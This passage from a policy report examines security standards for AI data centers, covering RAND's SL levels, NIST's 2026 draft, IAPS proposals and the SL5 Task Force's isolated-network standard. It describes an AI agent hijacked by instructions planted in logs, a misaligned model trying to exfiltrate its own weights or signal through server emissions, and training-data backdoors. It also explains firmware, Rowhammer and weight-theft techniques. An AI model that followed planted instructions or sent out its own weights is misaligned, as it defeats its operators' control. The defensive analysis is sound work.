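The plan does not mention RAND or its levels, but its wording is close to RAND's. RAND's 2024 report used the phrase "a determined and capable state actor" when explaining why SL5 was out of reach, and the plan calls for resistance to the "most" determined and capable ones. Nevo also describes SL5 as a benchmark for protection from the most capable adversaries. RAND's top two classes of attacker differ in determination. An intelligence agency running one of its hundred routine operations falls in the lower class, OC4, while one that commits a thousand people for years falls in the higher class, OC5. The words "most determined" would be redundant if the plan meant only OC4, so it probably means OC5.

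There are two good reasons for doubt. First, RAND's scale deals with the theft of weights, whereas the plan's stated concern is the sensitive data that agencies will put into the models. RAND excludes freely downloadable models from its scale, but the plan's requirement would still apply to an agency that ran one on secret data. Second, when the White House published the plan, the leading report on the subject said that SL5 was impossible, so officials may have meant the phrase as an aspiration. They did, however, call for new standards, which suggests that they did not think the existing ones were good enough.

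The plan probably means RAND's OC5 attacker but a wider set of things to protect. A facility could then satisfy the SL5 list and still fall short of the plan's standard, for instance if its weights were safe but a spy could read analysts' questions. RAND's 2026 design is closer to this broader scope because it covers the data users send to a model as well as the weights. The four bodies leading the work could clarify the requirement by adopting RAND's description of the attacker and stating which assets a facility must protect.

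### RAND's SL3 standard

RAND has also developed a standard for a lower level, SL3. Jair Aguirre of RAND gave a talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard" at the July workshop held by NIST (2026), where Thiergart also presented the SL5 Task Force's proposal. The 2024 list for SL3 gives an idea of what such a standard would cover. A developer at that level stores its weights on dedicated, centrally controlled devices, monitors for unusual access, runs an insider threat program and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems. It also follows NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information.

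An SL3 standard would protect against attackers two classes weaker than the one in the plan. It could still help agencies that buy from AI companies, because an assessor could check a developer against a written standard instead of relying on estimates. It would also be a sensible step toward the higher levels, since RAND generally advises organizations to implement one level properly before investing in the next. But concrete buildings and custom hardware take years, so RAND suggests that anyone who needs a high level soon start slow items like these in parallel.

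### Sabotage, loss of service and physical attack

RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not attacks that alter a model or put it out of service. It lists armed break-ins and military takeovers only as ways to get at the weights. The SL5 measures accept some loss of service to protect secrecy. For example, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix an urgent fault. The resulting outage may cost a company revenue, but it could leave a military unit without a system it depends on in the middle of an operation.

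A rival state may have more reason to sabotage a model than to steal it. Thiergart argues that this holds even if China has caught up with American developers and has little to gain from their weights. Once AI does much of the work of improving AI, a country could lose its lead after a short interruption, and subtle damage might go unnoticed for some time. Nevo suggests that an adversary could plant a hidden flaw in peacetime and exploit it in a war. If a sabotaged model left certain ships out of its reports and no one noticed, an intelligence agency could be worse off than if the model had been stolen.

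Attackers can also shut down the machines without touching the model, for example by tampering with the cooling controls. Repairs could then depend on parts from the attacker's own country. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a prediction that China would delay shipments of the generators and transformers needed to restore damaged sites.

Iran attacked commercial data centers in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. On March 1, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. AWS had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which protect against intruders but not against drones.

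*Iran Struck AWS Facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site because the centers supported its enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. A data center can evidently become a military target even if it holds no secrets.

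Within days of the strikes, AWS reported progress at the Emirati sites but expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In mid-September the company announced that it could not restore one of its three zones (separate groups of data centers) in the Emirates. Damage across several zones had also taken the whole Bahrain region effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that customers who had stored data only in the affected places lost it permanently.

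None of these accounts mentions stolen data. The strikes would not count as a security failure on a scale that measures only theft, and the protections required for an SL5 rating would not have kept the buildings running. Thicker walls offer limited help, and a former Justice Department prosecutor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) said data centers can do little about a bomb from an F-16. Protection against that kind of attack comes mainly from air defenses, distance, and having another site that can take over.

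But a backup site makes theft easier. RAND recommends that developers keep few copies of their weights, in closely controlled places, and lists less protected extra copies among the ways thieves get in. An operator that wants to survive a missile strike needs at least one more copy, far enough away to escape the same attack. AWS places the zones of a region within 60 miles of each other, which was too close in Bahrain. A classified facility would need a second accredited hall with spare accelerators, defended as strongly as the first, and an encrypted link or a courier to keep its data current.

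## What NIST's 2026 draft says about AI data centers

On July 27, 2026, NIST released a draft of Special Publication 800-239, its first public response to the Action Plan's call for data center standards. The draft is 21 pages plus references. It was written by Guo, of NIST's Computer Security Division, and Tomlinson, of its AI center. They cite the Action Plan in their introduction and assume that the facilities will train models as well as run them, which the plan does not specify.

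The draft compares AI data centers with supercomputers, the large machines on which scientists run simulations. NIST already had a 2024 analysis that divides a supercomputer into four zones and describes the threats to it. It also had an overlay, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), that adapts its catalog of controls to such machines. The team that drafted the overlay included staff from the Defense Department's supercomputing program and from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, so NIST has working ties to people who run large machines for secret work.

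### One request and one training job

Guo and Tomlinson keep the same four zones for AI:

- The access zone connects the data center to outside networks and checks who is coming in.
- The computing zone contains the accelerators and the fast networks between them.
- The data storage zone holds training data, documents and finished models.
- The management zone runs the software that configures, schedules and monitors everything else.

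Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarize last month's reports about a foreign port. The request arrives in the access zone at an AI gateway, a server that routes requests to accelerators with spare capacity. The gateway and the management zone also work together to track each person's usage and limit the rate of requests, and they can block forbidden content.

The model was not trained on the reports, so software looks them up in a vector database, which stores passages as lists of numbers so that a program can find those closest in meaning to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Companies usually keep the database on their ordinary IT systems or in a cloud, outside the AI data center. An agency would have to keep it on a system approved for the same classification as the reports.

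In the computing zone, accelerators hold the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. The accelerators read the weights repeatedly as they generate the answer piece by piece. The same memory holds the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, so it contains information from the secret reports while the model works. The answer goes back through the gateway, which can check it for sensitive information, and the operator logs both question and answer. In a classified hall, that log would need as much protection as the reports because it would show what the agency's analysts know and what they are trying to find out.

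A training job follows a different route. The data enter through a data transfer node, a server built to move files in bulk. They then go into object storage, a simple system that can hold enormous numbers of text, image and video files. Servers convert the raw files into tokens. A scheduling program in the management zone then assigns the job to thousands of accelerators.

Each group of accelerators works on a different batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results over the network, update the weights and start on the next batch. At intervals the servers save a checkpoint to the storage zone so the run can resume after a breakdown. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the state of the training run. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a full checkpoint in a common training format would take up five to six terabytes. When the run ends,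 a person should approve the new model before it goes into service.

A user's request and the response to it each carry a few kilobytes across the data center's outer boundary, while most training traffic stays within the computing and storage zones. A guard at the gateway can therefore inspect everything an ordinary user does but almost none of the training activity.

### Attacks below the operating system

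Most security software runs on a server's operating system, but some of the most serious threats in the draft are to components beneath it. One such component is the baseboard management controller, a small second computer on the motherboard that has its own network connection and works independently of the operating system. Administrators use it to restart a frozen machine, install firmware or read temperatures remotely.

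An attacker can use leaked credentials or an insecure interface to get into a controller and gain the administrators' powers. The attacker can then rewrite the UEFI, the firmware that starts the server before the operating system loads. The altered code runs first every time the machine starts, so it can feed false information to any security program that loads later. Wiping or replacing the disks may not remove it, because it can sit in a separate memory chip on the motherboard.

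The hall of 7,200 accelerators in the earlier example would have about 1,800 such controllers if each server held four accelerators. In its February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in on the management side can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating the management network as the most sensitive network in the building, isolating it, and vetting the companies that supply firmware. Guo and Tomlinson explain the attack in more detail but say less about how to arrange the network. Their remedy is a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that checks each piece of startup software before letting it run. It works well against altered firmware, as long as nobody tampered with the component itself.

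Accelerator memory can leak secrets without a break-in. If it isn't cleared between jobs, the next program on the same chip may receive memory that still contains the previous program's data. This could expose one commercial cloud customer's documents to another or, in a Top Secret hall, expose material from one compartment to a program run for analysts who aren't approved to see it.

Attackers can also corrupt the memory deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory cells so rapidly that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighboring rows, which the program has no permission to touch. Researchers demonstrated this on graphics processors in 2025 and used it to make machine learning models much less accurate. An attacker who shared a chip with an agency's model could damage the model this way without reading it.

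Chips also make such errors by themselves. A defective accelerator that passed factory tests may get certain calculations wrong without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. This can spoil an answer during inference, and during training it can spread into the whole model because the accelerators keep combining their results. Google looks for such errors with software checks, hardware screening and redundant systems. A military operator who finds corrupted weights may be unable to tell whether a bad chip or sabotage caused the damage.

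### Insiders, suppliers and links between sites

Employees and contractors with legitimate access can steal a model, sabotage it or expose it by accident. Fast internal networks make theft harder to stop. At 400 gigabits per second, a common rate inside a training cluster, someone could copy the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model from one machine to another in about 16 seconds. Getting the copy out of the building would take longer, but a guard who notices unusual traffic after a minute is too late to stop the transfer between machines.

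Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, because agents act on their own. An agent that repairs failed training jobs, for example, might need permission to read logs, move checkpoints and restart servers. If an attacker planted an instruction in one of those logs and the agent followed it, the attacker would gain all the agent's permissions. Background checks, the government's main defense against human insiders, have no obvious equivalent for software.

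Attackers without an insider can get in through suppliers. A foreign state may tamper with servers, accelerators or network equipment before delivery, and it can also tamper with software. In the last week of December 2022, some people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, also received a malicious package called torchtriton, named after one of PyTorch's components. Attackers have also uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Isolating a data hall from the internet would not keep out such hardware or software.

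AI has also shortened the time that defenders have to install a fix. Guo and Tomlinson cite a fall of "more than 1,000" since 2018 in the average gap between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it, but they do not give a unit. A shorter gap is bad for classified halls, which already install updates late.

Some developers now train a single model across several sites because one site cannot supply enough power. Microsoft has connected data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables for this purpose. These links carry internal traffic outside the sites, where an attacker can intercept it or secretly alter it in transit. The draft's section on remedies includes nothing specific to these links. At a classified facility, the existing rules for cables outside a SCIF would apply to each link.

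### Users, model owners and operators

Three parties may have to share an AI data center without fully trusting one another. Users want to keep their questions and documents private. The company that owns the model wants to stop others from copying or sabotaging the weights. The building's operator has to guard against malicious code that the users or the model's owner may bring in. Guo and Tomlinson call this a "trust dilemma."

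A US intelligence agency could easily be in this position if it used an AI company's unreleased model in a cloud company's classified region. The agency would not want either company's staff to read its intercepts, and the AI company would not want the agency or the cloud company to copy its model. The agency could avoid the dilemma by running a freely downloadable model in its own data hall, but it would have to give up using unreleased models.

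SecurityWeek describes a report in which Lava Labs, a security company, found that AI data centers face largely the same risks as ordinary ones. According to Lava Labs, AI does change how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how far the damage spreads. One reason is that systems designed for trusted operators now serve unrelated customers side by side.

The draft's main technical safeguard is confidential computing. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and decrypts data only inside it. Typically, the chip measures the software it is about to run and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. The model's owner checks the signature and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights. Users can run the same check before sending a question. The operator supplies the electricity and the machines but cannot read the weights or the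 questions.

All of this depends on the chip's integrity, because a state that altered the chip before delivery or extracted its built-in key could fake the check and collect everything. The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* gives highly sensitive national security settings as an example of where trusted execution environments may be insufficient. The agenda argues for a stronger form of hardware protection for weights, so stressing the weaknesses of existing products helps its case. Its concern is still relevant to the plan, which asks for protection from the attackers best able to tamper with chips. An agency could reasonably use confidential computing as one layer among several, but not as a substitute for controlling the building and the people in it.

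### The other remedies

Guo and Tomlinson also recommend zero trust, which continuously verifies the identity of every user, device and program, even inside the network. This suits the access and management zones well, but it is much harder to apply to the traffic between accelerators. That traffic often uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. This makes large training runs practical, but it also bypasses the operating system, where security software would normally inspect the traffic.

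The Foundation for American Innovation considers this a central gap in existing standards, which assume that the important traffic passes in and out of a data center, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, most of the traffic is internal and too heavy for ordinary inspection tools, and the inspection points "simply don't exist" in the networks that join accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that the scale and speed make monitoring very difficult. They suggest watching for unusual communication between programs, but do not explain how to do so at full speed or how much it would reduce performance.

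The two documents also treat checkpoints differently. Guo and Tomlinson discuss them mostly as a way to recover from failures, which happen daily and sometimes hourly in large clusters. They describe newer methods that need checkpoints less, such as having the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a step. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A long training run may save many checkpoints, and a thief who takes a late one gets most of the value of the finished model. The foundation therefore recommends guarding checkpoint storage as strictly as the most privileged systems. A high-security standard should adopt that advice, which costs little compared with redesigning a network.

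Several of the draft's remedies are ordinary good practice, such as extensive logging, human approval before a new model goes into service, and security planning from the start of the design. Only one is specific to high-security sites. Guo and Tomlinson write that operators at some of these sites can limit the speed of the gateways through which data enter and leave. They devote one sentence to the idea and give no figure for the limit.

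The right bandwidth limit depends on what a facility does. At the 100 kilobytes per second in the earlier example, a thief would need 94 days to copy the model out. If the same limit applied to incoming data, the operator would also need 94 days to load that model, so a facility that updates its models regularly would need a faster inbound connection or couriers carrying approved drives.

A speed limit is also weak protection against distillation, in which an attacker sends a model large numbers of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. At 100 kilobytes per second, an attacker could extract roughly two billion tokens of text a day, which is a large training set. The draft's defense is to log requests and look for suspicious patterns. That should work better in a classified hall than on a public service, because the hall has fewer users and its operators know who they are.

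### What the draft leaves to a companion effort

The draft covers only what Guo and Tomlinson call the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a companion initiative. They describe threats from suppliers and insiders, but most of the countermeasures would belong to that initiative. It would also cover the large cooling pipes and the escorts for uncleared technicians.

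Even within its scope, the draft only analyzes gaps and makes some basic recommendations. It does not sort facilities into levels or give an assessor anything to test. On NIST's web page for the draft, the field for control families reads "None selected." Guo and Tomlinson intend to write security guidelines later, based on this analysis.

Very little is public about the companion effort. NIST held a virtual workshop on July 22 and 23, just before it released the draft, and the event page, *Securing AI Data Center*, links the workshop to the plan's demand for new standards. According to the agenda, Tomlinson gave a talk called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework." The talk was probably about the companion effort, since the draft mentions work on a framework for the entire data center and Tomlinson also chaired the session on construction and physical security. No slides or text of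 the talk appear to be public.

According to the agenda, participants at the NIST event split into groups on computing, facilities, standards and supply chains. A speaker from the SL5 group proposed an overlay on the SCIF directive that would protect AI sites against signal leaks. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks, and the Defense Department's supercomputing program helped organize the event. The agenda lists nobody from the NSA, the National Security Council, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

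The public could comment on the draft until September 25. NIST warned that anyone may request the comments under the Freedom of Information Act, but it does not appear to have published them. There was no sign of a revised version by early December.

### What IAPS recommends

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Grunewald and Brass Gershovich of the AI policy think tank IAPS, goes further than NIST's draft. Drawing on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, it recommends a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against the most sophisticated states. It recommends that NIST's Computer Security Division develop the standard with NIST's AI center, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the NSA and industry. The two NIST offices wrote the draft together, but it lists no authors from the other agencies.

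A phased standard would be useful early on. Governments could require the first level in contracts and as a condition for exporting chips, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and customers. But work might stop once the easy phase is finished. Baseline practice will not keep out the attackers described in the Action Plan, and finished buildings are expensive to strengthen.

IAPS also argues that some necessary defenses do not exist yet. AI chips are probably poorly protected against attackers who work out encryption keys by measuring the chips' power use or radio emissions, and outside researchers can hardly check this because the designs are secret. The think tank proposes two new program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain.

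IAPS also wants AI companies to report break-ins, so that the government knows which attacks actually happen. Companies mostly have no duty to do so now, and OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant break-in in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to trace which data center components come from China and discourage their purchase. In its response to the plan, IAPS added that the Defense Department should vet and monitor everyone who works on the military and intelligence facilities, including the staff of contractors new to such work. NIST cannot order most of these measures, but what a data center standard could achieve would largely depend on them.

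### How far the draft meets the plan's request

An August 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as implementing the plan's call for technical standards. That description is generous, because the draft is an early step toward a voluntary guideline. NIST's March slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), use "standard" for something more formal than NIST's own guidelines, a document that a recognized body approves after reaching consensus. The draft may or may not lead to a standard in that sense.

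The draft does not cover the security the plan calls for, which makes the label matter more. Guo and Tomlinson mention state-sponsored attackers but do not estimate what such attackers can do or which defenses would stop them. An operator could follow every recommendation and still not know whether the facility would resist a top-priority operation by a foreign intelligence service. Their examples of sensitive data are personal and medical records and controlled unclassified information. They do not discuss classified data, which was why the plan called for these facilities, and NIST's guidelines would not bind classified systems anyway.

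The draft is more useful as groundwork. Its four zones give engineers and officials a common way to describe a data center, and most of its threats apply to a classified hall as much as to a commercial one. It also covers the protection of users' data and of model weights in one document, whereas the Action Plan covers them separately. Wiley's alert notes that earlier NIST publications began as guidance and later became requirements in federal contracts. If that happens again, the companies that build and operate data centers for the government would have to follow the final text whether or not it binds the agencies. Wiley expects most of the obligations to fall on operators, and fewer on model owners or users.

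An overlay for AI data centers would be the natural next step, and the Foundation for American Innovation recommends one. The foundation would start from NIST's high set of controls, which is for systems whose compromise could be catastrophic. NIST built its supercomputer overlay on the moderate set, which is for systems whose compromise would do serious harm. A facility for secret military work should start from at least the high set, although that set was not designed for training clusters.

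NIST finished its analysis of supercomputer security in 2024 and the overlay in 2026. If it completes the AI analysis in 2027 and works at the same pace, controls for the computing environment would follow in about 2029.

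## The SL5 draft standard: an isolated network where models can be trained

NIST may not finish controls for AI data centers before 2029, but a private group, the SL5 Task Force, published version 0.1 of its own standard in March 2026. The draft describes a sealed-off network on which an AI company could train, modify and run a frontier model. The network is meant to protect the model's weights from a top-priority operation by a leading state, the threat that defines RAND's SL5. Protecting the weights is much harder on a network that allows training than in the facility RAND proposed in August 2026, which only runs finished models.

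Like RAND's levels, the draft is about protecting the model, not government secrets, although it borrows heavily from the rules for classified buildings.

### The task force and its deadline

*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the task force as a nonprofit that started in March 2025 and had a technical group of about 100 people a year later. The members include security engineers from frontier AI developers, government security specialists, and companies that rent out data center space. A separate group of industry security executives advises the task force. It began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Thiergart now runs it as a separate organization called Security Level 5, which is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

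The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it does not expect them to operate at that level from the start. A company would construct the buildings and buy the hardware in advance, then turn on full protection within six months of deciding it needed to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* justifies this timeline by predicting that, without a special effort, AI will probably automate much of AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

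MATS describes the target as developers' "core internal operations," which would leave out public chatbots. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called it an open research question whether a company at SL5 could keep offering inference at all.

The latest known edition, updated on June 4, 2026, is still numbered 0.1. It adds text on vetting staff but keeps the open questions from March.

### A partial overlay

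The draft is an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalog of controls that classified systems already use. Many of the controls leave blanks for the organization to fill in. One, for example, requires vestibules with interlocking doors at locations the organization chooses. The task force specifies every entry and exit of the secure area, and adds that the vestibules need multifactor authentication and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. It does this for about 40 controls.

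The draft standard focuses on controls that take years to put in place, such as those for construction, chip purchases and vetting programs. Developers can add most other measures later, so the draft leaves them for a complete overlay that will build on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6. A developer could therefore meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still be far from SL5.

### Weight Enclaves and signed code

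The draft calls the isolated system the SL5 Network. It has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary computers, and all of it sits inside "Red Zones," rooms built to SCIF specifications. Red Zones have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The network can span several sites.

The network contains one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them. These systems include the accelerators for training, inference and fine-tuning, as well as tools for studying how a model works internally. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network link may directly join two enclaves. The draft describes the enclaves as air-gapped, and they are cut off from the outside world. However, each has a narrow, controlled connection to the rest of the SL5 Network so that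 staff can send in software and questions and get answers back.

A researcher with an idea for a better training method writes the code at a workstation outside the enclave and tries it on a small, less sensitive model. Code that has not passed full review may run outside the enclave, as long as it stays in a confined machine with few privileges. To use the method on the protected model, the researcher submits the code for testing. Once it passes, the company cryptographically signs it and sends it into the enclave, which runs only software on its approved list.

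If the training run then fails, the researcher cannot log in and try fixes one line at a time, because the draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave. The researcher has to read whatever logs come out, correct the code and submit it again. AI developers often debug interactively, so the rule could slow them down considerably. Thiergart has said the strict compartments typical of US government programs would reduce the industry's productivity too much. The looser rules outside the enclave are meant to avoid that.

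AI systems that do research are one of the main reasons for the looser rules. A protected model could design and code an experiment that runs outside the enclave while the model's weights stay inside. The task force treats such a model as a possible insider threat because it might try to send out its own weights if it were misaligned or an attacker had manipulated it.

### How slow the exit has to be

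Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so even an undetected attacker who controls all the software inside can't copy the model out any faster. The draft doesn't specify a rate; each operator chooses one based on the size of its model and the threat.

The figures below are therefore only an illustration. They are for a model of one trillion weights at one byte each, or 8 trillion bits. The table also shows how long it would take to send one set of gradients at two bytes per weight. Gradients are the corrections to every weight that accelerators calculate and share at each training step. The last column is based on four bytes of text per token.

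| Outbound limit | Time to copy the weights | Time to send one set of gradients | Text that can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits per second | About 25 years | About 51 years | 310 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | About 185 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours | About 44 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |

At 10 kilobits per second, the model would be obsolete long before a thief finished copying it. But if each reply appears at 50 tokens per second, the link can carry only about six replies at once. At 1 megabit per second it can carry about 600, which might be enough for a research team, but the company then has to discover the theft within three months. At 100 megabits per second, the limit gives almost no protection.

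A thief can also shorten these times by rounding each weight to four bits, which halves the size of the file but loses some quality. Extra copies of the model also help the thief. If five enclaves hold the same weights and each leaks a different fifth at 1 megabit per second, the thief has the whole model in about 19 days. An operator should therefore set a single combined limit for all its enclaves.

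The method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it, as the draft acknowledges. Someone could copy a model of 10 billion weights through a 1-megabit-per-second link in 22 hours. A model that generates video, or a study that records a model's internal activity, could produce more data than the link can carry. In such cases the operator needs other controls.

The draft suggests several ways to work within the limited bandwidth. The operator can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, combine results before sending them, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The protected model could also send out only a broad plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside the enclave work out the details.

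These measures don't stop someone from imitating the model through distillation, since even the 10-kilobit link could carry 27 million tokens of answers a day. Removing the reasoning makes the answers less useful for distillation, but the operator still has to control who asks questions and how many they ask.

A slow link does not protect the developer's methods either. Thiergart points out that an important secret can be a couple of lines of code, and cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Any of the links in the table could carry documents like those.

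### Training at more than one site

The limit on outgoing data largely rules out training one model in several places. Meta updated the largest Llama 3.1 model about a million times during pretraining, and the groups of accelerators had to share gradients at each update. At 1 megabit per second, one exchange for the trillion-weight model would take half a year. Some newer methods let sites work separately for several hundred steps before they share results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the 2,000 exchanges in a million-step run would still take about 1,000 years.

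The draft allows larger transfers on encrypted drives under guard. One set of gradients for this model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. But at one courier exchange a day, 2,000 exchanges would take about five and a half years, so drives are too slow for distributed training. They are adequate for moving a finished model. A company could pretrain a model in one large enclave and send copies to smaller enclaves that run or fine-tune it.

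This would seriously restrict developers that now train across several sites. They would have to find one site with enough electricity for the whole run, or train a smaller model.

The rest of the SL5 Network is less restricted. Its sites can exchange code and small experiments over ordinary fiber-optic cables if the traffic passes through two encryption devices in a row. The devices must come from different suppliers, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one, or has tampered with it, must still get through the other. The NSA already uses this principle for some classified networks and calls it the "Rule of Two."

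Each device has to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption equipment. The government and its contractors can also buy devices that the NSA has certified for classified traffic, and those are the preferred choice under the draft if the government will cooperate. Using two devices makes outages more likely, because a secure device stops all traffic when it fails. The task force has not yet worked out how to provide backups.

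The draft requires enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to be encrypted and to travel in a protected conduit of the kind the government uses for classified cables. For a SCIF, either one is enough. A protected conduit is feasible between two buildings on one campus, but if the rule also applies to links between cities, someone would have to protect and inspect hundreds of miles of it, which is hardly practical.

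The SL5 Task Force does not know whether any long-distance link, even one with several encryption devices, can keep out a leading state. Its *Open Questions* invites evidence on this point and says it could change the requirements. It also asks for new ways to train across sites using drives alone. Until someone finds one, training in a single building is the only option that clearly complies.

### Accelerators that do not trust their servers

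In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the accelerators and can usually read their memory. An attacker who takes over the operating system, or the small management computer beneath it, may then be able to read the weights. The draft therefore requires accelerators that protect themselves from the server around them.

As in other forms of confidential computing, the chip proves what software it has loaded before anyone sends it the weights. It accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Before decrypting the weights, it blocks server access to the relevant part of its own memory. It encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators, and encrypts its results before the server can access them.

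The accelerator also checks the signature on each small program that performs a calculation. An attacker who controls the server might still run approved programs in an unusual order that copies out data a little at a time. The draft suggests that the accelerator accept only an approved sequence of programs, or that engineers combine many steps into one larger program and examine it as a whole. It is unclear whether either approach is practical for training, because training software changes often and each change could require a new review.

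Nvidia's recent data center chips have a confidential computing mode that provides part of this, including memory the server cannot read and a signed proof of identity. The checks on sequences of calculations and the physical protection go beyond what this mode provides. The physical protection must cover the computing cores, where the weights have to be unencrypted while the chip uses them. The chip may need to erase its contents if someone tries to open it.

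Nobody can add such features to a finished chip, so the task force tells developers to write them into purchase contracts while the chip is still in design, and to test a sample of the delivered chips. A new accelerator usually takes several years to reach the market, so chips for an SL5 facility in 2028 would have to be in design already. The task force lists whether such chips will be available as an open question. In *AI Security Priorities*, outside experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's needs, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

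These protections depend on a chip that hasn't been tampered with, so the draft calls for chip companies to guard against tampering from design through production. It also mentions the Pentagon's trusted supplier program, which is open only to companies that work for the government and would suit only some components. Most advanced accelerators are made in Taiwan, and Thiergart does not think there is time to move the supply chain to the United States.

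Racks in an enclave must have their own shielding, in addition to the shielding around the room. It must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, so that only one part in 10 billion of the power gets out. Besides ordinary signal leaks, the task force worries that an advanced model could deliberately vary its servers' emissions to send a message. Builders would have to seal or filter every opening for a pipe or cable, which is awkward for racks that need large amounts of power and cooling water. The task force has not decided whether a weaker specification would be enough.

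### Training data that could carry an attack

A frontier model needs trillions of tokens of text, mostly from sources the developer does not control. The exit limit slows only outgoing data, so the text can enter quickly. But an attacker might plant documents that train the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. Other files might contain instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them. An attacker could also hide instructions in software to fool the AI that reviews it for security flaws.

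All outside data must first go to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools scan the data and move anything suspicious into quarantine, where people review either every item or a sample. The company keeps examples of the attacks it finds and records which version of the scanner checked each file, so it can rescan files when the scanners improve.

Human review is of limited use. Suppose a developer collects 15 trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the scanner flags one document in 10,000. Reviewers would have to read 1.5 million documents. At a minute each, this would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 people working full time for a year. The developer could afford to hire them, but a reviewer may see nothing wrong with a document that is harmful only in combination with others.

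Attacks that the scanner misses are a greater problem. The draft says that the best available defenses are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries." It calls for isolating the data and funding research, which may not succeed. The exit limit would still prevent a sabotaged model from quickly sending out its weights, but not from giving bad advice or writing flawed code.

### Vetting without the government's powers

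The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. People at the lowest two sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. SenL-3 adds limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts, and at SenL-4 staff must also give notice of travel. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the model weights, who accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

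Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and they must always go in pairs. Two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian, must also approve sensitive operations on the weights. Keeping two people in a hall around the clock requires at least nine staff working 40 hours a week, without allowing for holidays or sickness.

Research staff are a bigger problem. The entire SL5 Network is inside Red Zones, so anyone who works on it directly, even outside the enclaves, seems to need either the top level of vetting or a constant escort. A developer with hundreds of researchers would have to treat most of them as custodians, which defeats the purpose of having five levels. The task force may be working on this, since the overlay on the SCIF rules that Cosio, one of the draft's co-authors, presented at NIST's July workshop also covers secure work areas.

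A private employer can learn much less about its staff than the government can. The March edition had companies use a questionnaire modeled on the SF-86, the government's background form, and check the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use. For the top two levels, they would also interview the person and their references. But a company cannot search intelligence files for signs that a foreign service has approached an employee, and a capable service could recruit someone with a clean public record. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff.

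By June the SL5 Task Force had two options for screening staff. *Personnel Screening* describes a formal partnership in which the government would investigate staff and decide who is trustworthy. The task force considers this the stronger option, but the partnership may require new laws. The other option is the SenL system, which companies could use without the government's participation, although it would work much better if agencies shared information.

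The government's ordinary clearance process is of limited help to a developer that does no classified work, because such a developer normally has no sponsor for its staff. According to RAND, the process starts with a job offer and, if the job requires a clearance, a sponsor.

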